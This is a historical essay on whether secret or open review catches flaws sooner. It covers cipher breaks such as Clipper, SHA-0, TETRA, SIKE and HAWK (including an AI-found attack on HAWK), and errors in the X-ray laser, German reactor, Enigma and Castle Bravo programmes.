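In April 1993 the American government announced Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones that would let police with legal authority decrypt calls. The NSA designed the system for police access and the chip's cipher, Skipjack, which it kept secret. Every chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit access field that contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the encrypted key for that call (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits). The receiving chip would not work if the checksum was wrong, which was meant to stop users from omitting or replacing the field.

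Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that the checksum was too short. On average, one random field in 65,536 (2^16) passes. Blaze had a prototype card that could test a field in about 38 milliseconds, so he could expect to spend about 42 minutes finding one that passed. A call using that field would go ahead normally, but police who decrypted the field would find nonsense.

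Blaze did not need to know how Skipjack worked, so keeping the cipher secret did not protect the access system. The arithmetic is simple enough that the NSA's reviewers should have done it. With a 32-bit checksum, the same search would have taken about five years. The designers may have known this and accepted the weakness, since the serial number and the key left only 16 of the 128 bits for the checksum. The NSA replied that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would choose an easier way, which was fair, because callers could encrypt their conversation with something else first. The flaw became public 14 months after the chip was announced.

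Skipjack itself did much better. In 1993 the government let five outside cryptographers examine the secret design, and they reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Critics could not check this until the NSA declassified the cipher in June 1998. Within a day, Biham and Shamir had an attack on 16 of its 32 rounds. Within months, they and Alex Biryukov had extended it to 31 rounds (*Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, 1999). The method is related to differential cryptanalysis. The attacker looks for a difference between two messages that can never occur at some point inside the cipher, and rules out every key that would produce it.

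The attack on 31 rounds was only slightly faster than trying all 2^80 keys, and it did not work against all 32. Another researcher claimed in 2002 to have broken the full cipher, but a paper he co-wrote in 2009 acknowledged that nobody had a working attack. The 80-bit key is too short for modern use, but its length was public from the start. The thin margin of one round may mean that the NSA already knew the technique and added just enough rounds to defeat it, or that the agency was lucky.

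The NSA therefore produced a sound cipher and a weak access field for the same chip. Block ciphers were the agency's traditional work, but police access of this kind was a new problem, as was the one Dual Counter Mode was meant to solve. Secret review seems to have worked best where the agency had long experience, though with so few cases this is only a tentative conclusion.

### The NSA's repair of SHA-0

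In May 1993 NIST published SHA-0, a hash function designed by the NSA. Like MD5, it produces a short fingerprint of a file, and its fingerprints are 160 bits long. This kind of hash function fails if somebody can find a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint. In 1994 the NSA announced that it had found a flaw and proposed a correction, but did not describe the flaw. The corrected version, SHA-1, became the standard in 1995.

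The correction added one small operation, a rotation, to the way SHA-0 expands its input. SHA-0 takes 16 words of 32 bits from the file and expands them into 80, making each new word by XORing four earlier ones. XOR works on each bit position separately, so the fifth bit of every new word depends only on the fifth bits of earlier words. An attacker can therefore look for a useful pattern of differences in a single position, where the 16 starting bits allow only 65,536 possibilities. SHA-1 also rotates each new word by one place, which mixes the positions.

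Outsiders needed four more years to find the flaw the NSA had seen. *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* (1998), by Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, described a way to find a collision in about 2^61 steps, compared with 2^80 for the obvious method. Their attack did not work on SHA-1. Researchers produced an actual collision for SHA-0 in 2004 and for SHA-1 in 2017, so the rotation gave users 13 more years.

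SHA-0 is the best case for closed review among the NSA's public designs, because the agency found and fixed its own error well before anyone else found it. But its reviewers had missed the error before publication, and the public knows about it only because NIST had already issued the standard. If the NSA had noticed the error a year earlier, SHA-1 would have been the first version, and nobody outside would have learned of the flaw. The agency's reviewers may have caught many other errors before publication, but historians cannot count them.

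### Deliberate weaknesses

Some designers of secret ciphers made them weak on purpose. These ciphers are not evidence that secret reviewers miss mistakes, since the reviewers may have known about the weakness. They do show that secrecy also prevents users from finding out what they have bought.

GEA-1 encrypted mobile data on second-generation phone networks from the late 1990s. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) was responsible for the design and kept it secret. In *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021), Beierle, Derbez and colleagues analysed a copy from an anonymous source. The cipher uses a 64-bit key to fill three registers of 31, 32 and 33 bits, and XORs their outputs to produce the bits that encrypt the data. The 31-bit and 33-bit registers together have 2^64 possible states, but the set-up procedure can reach only 2^40 of them.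 An attacker can list the output for all 2^32 states of the 32-bit register, then run through the 2^40 states of the other two and look for a match. This takes about 2^40 steps instead of 2^64, roughly 17 million times fewer.

The researchers generated many random ciphers of the same form and found that a loss this large almost never happens by chance. ETSI then told journalists that export rules had limited the cipher's strength. Its successor, GEA-2, was also weaker than its key length implied, but the researchers found no sign that this was deliberate.

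TETRA, a radio standard used by police forces and emergency services in many countries, dates from the mid-1990s. ETSI shared its ciphers only with companies that signed a confidentiality agreement. Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels of the Dutch company Midnight Blue extracted the ciphers from a radio and published their findings in 2023. They found that TEA1, the version for commercial use and wider export, cuts its 80-bit key down to 32 bits, so a laptop can try every possible key in about a minute. ETSI attributed the reduction to export controls. The researchers found no weakness in TEA2, the version for European police.

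They also found an apparently honest mistake that affected all of the TETRA ciphers. A radio uses the network's time to generate the stream of bits that encrypts its messages, but it does not check that the time signal is genuine. An attacker who imitates a base station can set the radio's clock back, make it repeat an old stream and use that stream to decrypt recorded messages. This mistake and the deliberate weakness both stayed out of public view for more than 25 years. Whatever ETSI's reason for it, the secrecy that hid the short key also kept away people who might have noticed the clock problem. ETSI decided in late 2023 to publish the ciphers.

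### Errors in open designs and open proofs

Flaws in open designs can also go unnoticed for years. SIKE was a key-exchange method meant to resist quantum computers. David Jao and Luca De Feo published the underlying idea in 2011, and a larger team submitted SIKE to NIST in 2017. In July 2022 NIST moved it to the fourth round of its competition. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that needed about an hour on one core of an ordinary computer, as *Post-quantum encryption contender is taken out by single-core PC and 1 hour* reported. Researchers had been able to inspect the underlying idea for 11 years and SIKE itself for less than five.

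In SIKE, each side sends some extra points on a curve so that the other can finish the calculation, and these points revealed the secret. Christophe Petit had shown in 2017 that attackers could use such points to break some unusual variants. The attack on SIKE also needed a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. A reader commenting on *SIKE Broken* (Schneier, 2022) called it embarrassing that mathematicians had the means of attack for more than a decade before anybody used the problem in a cipher. The people who knew the theorem did not study ciphers, and publication alone did not connect them with the people who did.

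Errors in claimed attacks have come to light much faster. On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that would have undermined much of the lattice cryptography meant to replace RSA. Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick each found a bug in one step. Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, quotes the note Chen added that day, in which he wrote that he did not know how to fix it.

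Daniel Simon, whose work in the 1990s helped inspire the quantum algorithm that threatens RSA, made a similar claim in August 2026. His paper, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026), presented a fast solution to a problem that older results connect to lattice ciphers. The archive received the paper on 3 August and released it on 6 August (fprox, *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, 2026). By 9 August, readers on a public chat server had found gaps in two of its lemmas (Marin Ivezic, *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, 2026). Simon took part in the discussion and posted a revised proof on 11 August, and that night the cryptographer Daniel Apon answered with a one-page counterexample.

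On 15 August, nine days after the paper's release, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) proved in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* that the algorithm itself cannot work, so repairing the original proof would not help. Each quantum sample in the algorithm comes with a random label. Simon's method depends on little more than the top third of each label's bits, and they proved that any algorithm of this type with so little information does almost no better than guessing. They also released a version of the argument for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Bernstein (2026) summarizes the result as a lower bound of 2^(n/9) on the resources required, which grows exponentially with the problem size n. Seyoon Ragavan had advised Simon on the original paper. Simon revised the paper again in October, but the refutation still holds.

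Readers checked both claims quickly, partly because so much depended on them. Readers of a proof also know where to look for errors, since every step has to hold and one bad step invalidates the proof. A new cipher's designers claim that no fast attack exists, but there are no steps to check, so someone has to invent an attack to refute them.

### HAWK

HAWK, a digital signature scheme, is the most recent example of an open design with a flaw that reviewers missed. Its designers presented it at a conference in December 2022 and later entered it in a NIST competition for signatures that quantum computers cannot forge. It was fast, and its signatures were only 555 bytes long. On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST announced in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) that HAWK was one of the nine schemes advancing.

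HAWK disguises a simple lattice, the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates, by describing it in different terms. The private key is a table, B, that gives this description. The public key, Q, records the lengths of B's columns and the angles between them, but not the columns themselves. A forger has to work back from Q to B, or to another table that fits Q equally well.

Researchers had come close to an attack several times. In 2024 Luo and colleagues found a symmetry of the lattice that broke one of HAWK's security assumptions, and the designers rewrote the assumption to allow for it. In May 2025 van Gent and Pulles proved in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* that knowing one further symmetry would halve the number of bits of security. They did not know how to find one and judged HAWK unaffected. Pulles (2025) presented the result at NIST's conference that September. In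 May 2026 NIST's report still said earlier methods did not appear to apply to HAWK's number system, and asked for more analysis of it.

The next attempt was mistaken. On 25 June, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, described an attack that would have been fast for keys of any size if four unproven assumptions held. Two outsiders, Apon and Markku-Juhani Saarinen, examined it. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, describes programming most of the attack in two days with AI models. The attack succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at a toy size of 8 and in none of 51 at size 16. One assumption was that a certain count would grow slowly, but it rose from 242 to 87,330 between the two sizes. Nelson and colleagues conceded the error on 30 June.

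By then Anthropic had a real attack, which it shared with HAWK's designers in June. Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released, found it in about 60 hours of work for roughly $100,000. According to Anthropic, the person in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly helped with project management. The key idea came from two copies of the model working together. One had rejected it too early as unworkable, and the other found a way to use it.

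Straznickas and Weis (2026) explain the attack in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. The entries of B are polynomials with n coefficients each, where n is 512 or 1,024 for the proposed keys. Flipping the sign of every odd-power coefficient turns B into another table, τ(B). The attacker looks for V = B⁻¹τ(B), the table that gives τ(B) when B is multiplied by it. Nobody can calculate V directly without B, but V satisfies equations whose coefficients come from the public key alone. The whole-number solutions of those equations form a lattice with n dimensions, while the direct attack that HAWK's designers had considered works in a lattice with 2n.

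V is also one of the shortest vectors in the new lattice. For n = 512 there are 514 shortest vectors, and V and its negative can be identified by which of their coefficients are odd or even. V provides the kind of symmetry that van Gent and Pulles had described, and their method uses it to produce a working key. The hardest step is a search for short vectors in 257 dimensions, whereas the designers had based their estimate on 452.

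| Key | Designers' estimate of the cost | Upper limit with the new attack | Less rigorous estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | about 2^81 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | about 2^147 |

Anthropic describes this as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. That fits the less rigorous estimate, but the upper limits reduce the exponents by only 28% and 37%. None of these attacks is practical. For HAWK-256, a smaller version the designers published as a practice target, Anthropic says key strength falls from 2^64 to 2^38. Straznickas and Weis recovered the private keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, each in a few hours on one server.

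HAWK's designers had known about the attack for weeks when Anthropic published it on 28 July, and they withdrew the scheme the next day. They wrote in their notice on the Hawk website that obvious repairs, such as doubling the key size, would leave the scheme unable to compete with existing standards.

The flaw had therefore been open to inspection for about three and a half years, including two rounds of NIST's competition. None of the tools was new. All the earlier attacks on this kind of problem that Straznickas and Weis know of used only one symmetry of the number system, complex conjugation. Using only that symmetry in their construction would give a lattice of 3n/2 dimensions instead of n. The researchers seem to have shared a blind spot, like the reviewers in the earlier calculation who all overlook the same half of the flaws. But Van Gent told Leiden University that only one modest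 step had been missing, and Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. According to the university's article, a human reached similar results later the same week. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security vendor, reports that a draft dated 17 July describes a weaker attack, which another researcher had developed using OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Open research also supplied much of what Claude used. Claude began with a long review of the published literature and relied on methods by Ducas and by van Gent and Pulles. Without access to that literature, a company with a private model would have had to invent much more. But a closed company found the last step before the open field did, and it could have kept the result secret.

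The attack was easy to verify because anyone could run the program on a practice key. At the same time, Anthropic announced an improved attack on a version of AES with 7 of its 10 rounds. This attack requires far too much computation to run, so people had to check the mathematics instead. The model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers took almost a month to become confident that it was right. On the blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green calls such checking the new bottleneck, because models are better at producing plausible results than correct ones.

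### Comparing the dates

| Design or claim | Origin | Public from | Flaw reported | Time in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper's access field | Secret | April 1993 | June 1994 | 14 months |
| SHA-0 | Secret | May 1993 | 1994 by the NSA, 1998 by outsiders | about 1 year, 5 years |
| Skipjack | Secret | June 1998 | None in the full cipher | |
| Dual Counter Mode | Secret | July or August 2001 | August 2001 | Between a day and a month |
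| SIKE | Open | 2017 (idea from 2011) | July 2022 | Under 5 years (11 for the idea) |
| HAWK | Open | December 2022 | June 2026, published in July | 3½ years |
| Chen's algorithm | Open | 10 April 2024 | 18 April 2024 | 8 days |
| Nelson and colleagues' attack | Open | 25 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 5 days |
| Simon's algorithm | Open | 6 August 2026 | 9 August, refuted on 15 August | 3 days, 9 days |

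These times measure different things in different rows. Dual Counter Mode lasted only a few days after release, which reflects badly on the reviewers who had it beforehand. The eight days that Chen's algorithm lasted are instead to the credit of the people who read it after release. A fair comparison would count from the day the designers finished and include every check before release, but the NSA has not published such records, and open researchers rarely keep them.

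The flaws also differed in difficulty. A few lines of algebra were enough to break Dual Counter Mode, while the attacks on SIKE and HAWK needed ideas that many specialists had missed. The flaws in the open designs may have taken longer to find because only hard ones were left by the time these designs became prominent, so the longer times don't show that open review is slower. SIKE and HAWK had also attracted far more attention than most open ciphers, which may contain easy flaws that nobody has looked for.

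The secret designs that have become public are also an odd sample. The NSA chose to release Skipjack and propose Dual Counter Mode, while many of the ciphers that protect American government secrets are still classified. The classified ciphers may have had better reviewers than a mode intended for public use.

Finally, the dates in the table are when somebody reported each flaw, and somebody may have found it earlier. If an intelligence agency had broken SIKE in 2018 or HAWK in 2024, it would have had good reason to keep that secret, and the table would not show it.

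## Case histories of errors inside secret wartime and weapons programmes

Letters, memos and inquiry reports from inside a secret programme sometimes show why nobody corrected an error sooner, whereas the date somebody reported it does not. In four well-documented cases, historians know what the insiders believed, who could have corrected them and what prevented it.

### Livermore's X-ray laser

In the early 1980s, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, were working on a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Thin rods around the bomb would turn some of its energy into X-ray beams in the instant before the blast destroyed the rods. In theory, each beam could disable a missile thousands of kilometres away. The idea gained importance in March 1983, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme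 to defend the United States against missiles. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons design, was responsible for the laser. Its best-known advocates were Edward Teller, who had helped found the laboratory and led the development of the hydrogen bomb, and Teller's protégé Lowell Wood.

The tests took place underground, and each one destroyed the laser. The physicists measured the beam's brightness by recording the X-rays coming off a set of reflectors. After a test in December 1983 seemed to succeed, the Livermore physicist George Maenchen pointed out that the bomb might heat the reflectors until they gave off a signal of their own. A reading of 100 units could then mean 90 from the laser and 10 from the reflectors, or 10 from the laser and 90 from the reflectors. The team couldn't tell which, because it had not measured the reflectors' signal separately.

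In August 1984, physicists at Los Alamos, the country's other nuclear design laboratory, checked Livermore's results by adding a laser to one of their own tests. They measured the output in a different way and found little or no sign that the laser had worked. Paul Robinson of Los Alamos then wrote to Livermore that he and his colleagues doubted that anyone had demonstrated an X-ray laser, and that Livermore's managers were losing credibility by not standing up to Teller and Wood. In 1985 Los Alamos physicists measured the reflectors' own signal and found that oxygen in them had been producing false readings. Livermore revised its results that summer.

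In November 1985 the Los Angeles Times reported that a measuring device had a design flaw, and two members of Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to investigate. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) agreed with the Department of Energy that there had been no "design flaw" as such, but did not explain why, because the reason was classified. It confirmed that earlier measurements of the laser's power had been inaccurate. By then, all the critics named in the newspaper accepted that the programme had produced laser light, and disagreed only about how much. They were participants in the programme or its official reviewers.

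The critics wanted Livermore to fix its instruments before the next test. Members of Congress asked for a delay, but the Pentagon refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressmen's Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon*. Los Alamos had proposed a new sensor, but Livermore replied that this would take six months and hurt the programme politically, and used a different reflector instead. GAO saw no need for a delay, and the outcome supports that view. Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser* recounts that the test went ahead on 28 December 1985 and showed that the beam was dimmer than the physicists had thought.

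### Teller's letters and Woodruff's replies

While the physicists argued about reflectors, Teller was writing to senior officials. In December 1983 he wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser. A year later he wrote to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, and Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator. The later letters were mostly about Super-Excalibur, a much brighter version of the original Excalibur design. Super-Excalibur existed mainly as a theory, but Teller told Nitze that a single device the size of a desk might be able to destroy every Soviet land-based missile.

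Woodruff drafted replies to Keyworth and Nitze. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, told him he would prefer that he not send them, and Woodruff did not. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) compared Teller's letters with the drafts and with what Livermore had said through official channels. GAO used phrases such as "foreseeable future" in place of dates that remain classified.

| Subject | Teller's letters | Woodruff's unsent drafts | Livermore's official statements |
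|---|---|---|---|
| Match between three test measurements and predictions | "Essentially quantitative agreement" | "Solid qualitative agreement" | Quantitative agreement for two, qualitative for the third |
| Readiness | Ready for engineering | Not ready, with many physics questions open | More data needed to judge whether a weapon was feasible |
| Excalibur | In the foreseeable future | Not this century at current funding, but in the foreseeable future with about $150 million a year more | In the foreseeable future, if funded |
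| Super-Excalibur | Possible in principle within a few years, with considerable luck | A weapon like the one described to Nitze was "not impossible, but very unlikely" | A goal, with no date |

The official statements in the top two rows come from a memo that Woodruff himself sent to Keyworth and others in January 1984, about two weeks after drafting his reply. For two of the three measurements, he called the agreement with predictions "excellent", which is stronger than Teller's wording. GAO also found that people at Livermore had no agreed figure for how close a match had to be to count as quantitative, so part of the quarrel was over words that had no fixed meaning.

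GAO concluded that Livermore officials, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of those he objected to. It also asked Livermore scientists who knew the programme whether Teller's statements were accurate, and they disagreed with one another. Most of those who gave an opinion thought Super-Excalibur was at least conceivable within a few years. These findings undermine the popular version of the story, in which one honest manager opposed two men who were overselling the programme.

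GAO's findings don't clear Teller, though, because GAO did not try to judge whether anybody's claims were correct. It compared them with the official statements, so if the whole laboratory was too optimistic, Teller could match those statements and still be wrong. Livermore officials also began to mention Super-Excalibur's brightness only shortly after Teller's 1984 letters, and GAO did not check whether they had repeated his claim about destroying the whole Soviet force. When a congressional committee asked Batzel about that claim in February 1986, he said that no data supported it.

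Batzel had reasons for holding the replies back. He told GAO that Keyworth was a physicist who had been briefed on the laser and knew that Teller was a "technical optimist". He objected to the letter to Nitze because it asked for money, and such requests were supposed to go through the Department of Energy. He suggested that Woodruff make his case to Nitze in person, which Woodruff did for about two hours in February 1985.

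But spoken corrections reached only some of the people who needed them. Woodruff met briefly with Keyworth, left nothing in writing with Nitze, and never corrected Teller's letter to McFarlane. He could not get a meeting with William Casey, the director of the CIA, whom Wood had briefed in April 1985 using test results that Livermore corrected a few months later. Two reviewers appointed by the Department of Energy later reported that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken for themselves rather than the laboratory. The recipients whom one reviewer contacted did not feel misled. The other reviewer, George Dacey, defended Batzel's right to stop the letters but conceded that the record would have been more complete with Woodruff's views in it.

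Woodruff gave up his post in October 1985 and filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran the laboratory, in April 1987. Somebody mailed a copy to a group of scientists, most of whom opposed SDI, and that October the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987) reported the story. Woodruff told the newspaper that the public would never learn which technical claims he meant, because they were "legitimately classified". The university called the affair a valid difference of opinion. In 1988 Energy Secretary John Herrington said that scientists should settle such disputes inside the laboratory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*.

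Hardman (2016), in *UC Berkeley*, an essay hostile to the laboratory, says that five of the eight scientists GAO interviewed for its report later claimed GAO had misrepresented them, and that Livermore hired one of the three investigators soon after the report came out. A congressman demanded a retraction. GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*, replying that some scientists might have changed their minds but that it had accurately reported what they said at the time. Hardman also says that senior Livermore officials saw a draft but Woodruff never received a copy. GAO says in the report that its staff discussed the results with Woodruff and that he generally agreed. The complaints cast doubt on GAO's account of the scientists' opinions, but less on its comparison of the letters with official statements, which relied on documents.

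### Was secrecy to blame for the X-ray laser?

Batzel stopped Woodruff's letters because of concerns about management and budgets, not classification. Woodruff had addressed them to officials whom Teller had already written to about the same secrets. The director of an unclassified laboratory could have stopped such letters for the same reasons.

Secrecy did more harm afterwards, because Woodruff could not take the technical argument to physicists outside the programme. By the summer of 1985 people inside it knew that the measurements were wrong, yet funding kept rising until 1987, the year the dispute became public. The timing is only weak evidence that publicity caused funding to fall, since budgets take time to change and later tests also went badly.

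Some outside physicists did get access to classified material, through a panel set up by the American Physical Society, which published its study of beam weapons in April 1987. According to the summary printed in The Scientist's *APS*, the panel concluded that the technology would have to improve by factors of 100 to a million or more. It also said many of the physical ideas behind the X-ray laser had to be proven before anyone could judge the laser's use in missile defence. Their access helped, but getting the report cleared for release took months.

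Open research on X-ray lasers also produced a mistaken claim. In 1972 a group at the University of Utah fired an ordinary laser at a layer of copper sulphate in gelatin, found spots on X-ray film behind it, and announced that they had made an X-ray laser. Hecht reports that the excitement faded quickly when other laboratories couldn't reproduce the result, although nobody established what had made the spots.

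An unclassified project at Livermore provides a closer comparison. Peter Hagelstein, who had designed the more powerful of the bomb-driven lasers, worked on another X-ray laser that used a large fusion laser instead of a bomb. In July 1984 it produced strong X-rays, but the team couldn't identify their wavelengths with its spectrometer. Using a new one, the team measured them at 20.6 and 20.9 nanometres instead of the expected 18.3. By October the group had reported amplification of about 700 at a conference, where a Princeton physicist also reported about 100 with a much smaller machine.

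The open group dealt with its measurement problem in about three months, while the secret group took at least a year and a half. But a fusion laser can fire several times a day with the same equipment, whereas the bomb-driven laser was tested only a handful of times in five years, and only one other American laboratory could carry out such a test. The expense of repeating the experiment probably slowed correction at least as much as the secrecy did, and would have slowed it in an open programme too.

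### German graphite

A nuclear reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Two candidates in 1940 were graphite, which was plentiful, and heavy water, which was scarce. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, one of Germany's best experimental physicists, reported to the German army's uranium project that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. This was true of his sample but not of pure graphite.

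The usual explanation is that the sample contained traces of boron. A boron atom absorbs about as many slow neutrons as 200,000 carbon atoms, so graphite with five boron atoms per million absorbs about twice as many neutrons as pure graphite. In some accounts, the cause was instead nitrogen in the air trapped between the graphite blocks. In either case, Bothe's measurement included neutrons absorbed by something other than carbon, much as the Livermore team's measurements included a signal from its reflectors as well as from its laser.

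At Columbia University in New York, Leo Szilard had learned from a manufacturer that commercial graphite could contain boron. He and Enrico Fermi obtained purer graphite, and in 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured its neutron absorption and found it low enough for a reactor. Szilard wanted to keep the figure secret. By Szilard's account, Fermi lost his temper and gave way only after a senior colleague, George Pegram, supported the idea. Fermi's team built the first reactor, which started up in December 1942 with about 350 tonnes of graphite.

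According to Quist, the United States had almost no restrictions on scientific publication before 1940. That year a few physicists began to withhold results on fission, though no law required it, because they feared helping Germany. By the middle of the year the practice was well established. In *Secrets*, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein describes how the discoverers of plutonium later sent two letters to *Physical Review* but held back the details until after the war.

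The physicists had good reason to worry about publication. In early 1939 Szilard had asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris not to publish its measurements of the neutrons released in fission. The group published anyway, and in April scientists in Göttingen and Hamburg alerted the German authorities to the possible uses of a chain reaction. But if Columbia had published its graphite figure in 1940, Bothe would have had reason to suspect his sample.

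Of the four cases, this one supports secrecy most strongly, because a rival got an important number wrong and the people who had the right one did not help. How much the secrecy mattered depends on what the Germans knew. In April 1941, three months after Bothe's report, Wilhelm Hanle wrote a report for the German project on how to detect boron and cadmium, both strong neutron absorbers, in carbon. He had therefore identified the likely problem without help from Columbia.

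After the war Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, blamed Bothe's measurement for the decision to use heavy water, and many popular histories repeated this. The historian Mark Walker and the physicist Hans Bethe argued instead that the army's weapons office learned from Hanle's work that pure enough graphite would do, but judged it too expensive. Heavy water looked like the better choice because Germany had captured a Norwegian plant that made it. On this account the error was corrected within the secret programme, and officials chose heavy water because of cost, which later turned out badly.

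Walker's version is more convincing, because it explains what happened to Hanle's report. But even in that version, Bothe's mistake probably did some harm, because an official who had read a discouraging measurement by a famous physicist and a later note about impurities would have been less willing to pay for tonnes of purified graphite than one who had seen Fermi's figure. Its effect on the war was smaller still. In 1942 the German army decided that an atomic bomb would come too late to matter and gave up control of the project. A working graphite reactor might have changed that decision, but Germany would still have needed an enormous industrial effort to build a weapon.

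American secrecy kept the graphite figure from Germany, but it also gave other governments a reason to investigate. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on fission had disappeared from Western journals. He concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Four decades later, supporters of Livermore's X-ray laser used the same reasoning to ask for more money, arguing that Soviet physicists had stopped publishing on X-ray lasers in 1977 because they had begun a secret programme.

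### German reviews of Enigma

The German armed forces encrypted much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine that replaced each letter by passing an electrical signal through rotors. Polish mathematicians first broke the military version in December 1932. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park in Britain read a large share of the traffic during the Second World War. German officers investigated the machine's security several times and concluded each time that it was sound.

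One reason was the machine's number of possible settings, which was impressive but misleading. In the army's version, an operator could choose and order three of the five rotors in 60 ways. The rotors had 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 starting positions. Ten cables on the front of the machine then swapped letters in pairs, in any of about 1.5 × 10^14 arrangements. Multiplying these gives about 1.6 × 10^20 settings, far too many to try.

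The codebreakers avoided trying every Enigma setting by guessing a phrase that was likely to appear in a message, such as the heading of a weather report, and working out what each rotor setting would imply about the plugboard cables. If a rotor setting implied that A was connected to both F and K, for example, it was wrong, because each letter could be swapped with only one other. They therefore had to search only the 60 × 17,576 rotor settings, or about a million, which machines called bombes could test in hours.

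Enigma also never encrypted a letter as itself, which helped the codebreakers place their guess. If they lined up a 20-letter guess with the wrong part of a message, there was a 54% chance that at least one letter would match, ruling out that position at once.

The German navy had several warnings that the Allies were reading its Enigma messages. In September 1941 a British submarine appeared at a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands where U-boats had arranged to meet. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected that the British were reading his orders. Erhard Maertens, the head of naval communications, investigated and concluded that Enigma was secure. Another inquiry in early 1943 attributed the U-boats' troubles mainly to radar and direction finding. That August German military intelligence passed on a report from Switzerland that the Allies were reading the U-boats' orders,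 and the navy again concluded that Enigma was secure.

The German inquiries into Enigma's security were reasonable. The Allies did have better radar and direction finding. German codebreakers were also reading a British naval cipher that carried estimates of U-boat positions, so investigators could check whether the British might have obtained those estimates without breaking Enigma. In most cases they could have. But Britain sent intelligence from Enigma through more secure channels and tried to give each attack a plausible cover, such as a reconnaissance plane that the victims could see. These precautions removed most of the evidence of the break from the material the investigators studied.

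The historian R. A. Ratcliff, in *Delusions of Intelligence* (2006), puts much of the blame on how Germany organised its cryptology. The army, the navy, the air force, the high command, the Foreign Office and Hermann Göring ran about half a dozen separate agencies, which were often rivals and shared little. For most of the war, no single body was responsible for testing every cipher. Investigators tended to examine suspicious incidents one at a time and to look for spies, captured documents or careless operators. The Allies combined far more of their work, so a clue from one network could help them break another.

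In the second half of 1944 the German navy assigned a lieutenant, Hans-Joachim Frowein, and a small staff to try to break Enigma. Earlier reviews had instead asked whether recent events had an innocent explanation. Frowein later told Allied interrogators that within about six months he had worked out a way to recover the settings of the four-rotor naval machine. The method required about 25 letters of correctly guessed text and a large collection of punched cards. The navy changed some of its rotor rules as a result, but by then the war was almost over.

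Frowein's success suggests that Germany had people who could find the weakness but had not asked them to look for it in this way. Compartmentalisation made this more likely, because the people who investigated suspicious losses often did not know how to break ciphers. Other causes were unrelated to secrecy. Maertens was reviewing a system he was responsible for, and finding it insecure would have meant replacing tens of thousands of machines during a war.

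Publishing Enigma's design would probably not have helped much. Hardly anyone outside government studied cipher machines in the 1930s, so more of its reviewers would have been hostile than friendly. The German navy did not understand the problem, but it gained some protection on 1 February 1942 when, as a precaution, it gave the Atlantic U-boats a four-rotor version of the machine. Bletchley Park could not read most of the U-boats' traffic for the next ten months.

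A more unified organisation could also miss a broken cipher, as Britain's did. The Germans were reading the cipher used for Atlantic convoy traffic, and the British navy did not replace it until June 1943, after decrypted Enigma messages had shown that it was compromised. Without access to its opponent's secrets, Britain might have trusted the cipher for longer. Germany never had such access, and most of its cryptologists learned that Enigma had been broken only after 1974, when the British government allowed a retired officer to publish the story. As with graphite, secrecy had kept a rival from discovering its mistake, in this case for decades.

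### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. Designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 6 megatons of TNT, with a likely range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, two and a half times the prediction.

The public histories trace the error to lithium in the bomb's fuel. Lithium has two stable forms, and the designers had treated one of them as almost inert, but in the test it contributed a great deal to the explosion. Harold Agnew, a later director of Los Alamos, told the historian Richard Rhodes that the people who measured the relevant reactions had entirely missed the one involving this form of lithium.

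It is hard to name anyone who could have corrected the error before the test. Bravo came only 16 months after the first full-scale American hydrogen bomb test, which had used a different fuel. Physicists outside the programme had no particular reason to measure how lithium-7 behaved under the conditions inside a bomb. The government could have asked them to, but the Soviet Union would have learned from the request that American designers were interested in lithium. Even in a fully open field, few laboratories could have made the measurement, and they might have shared the designers' assumption.

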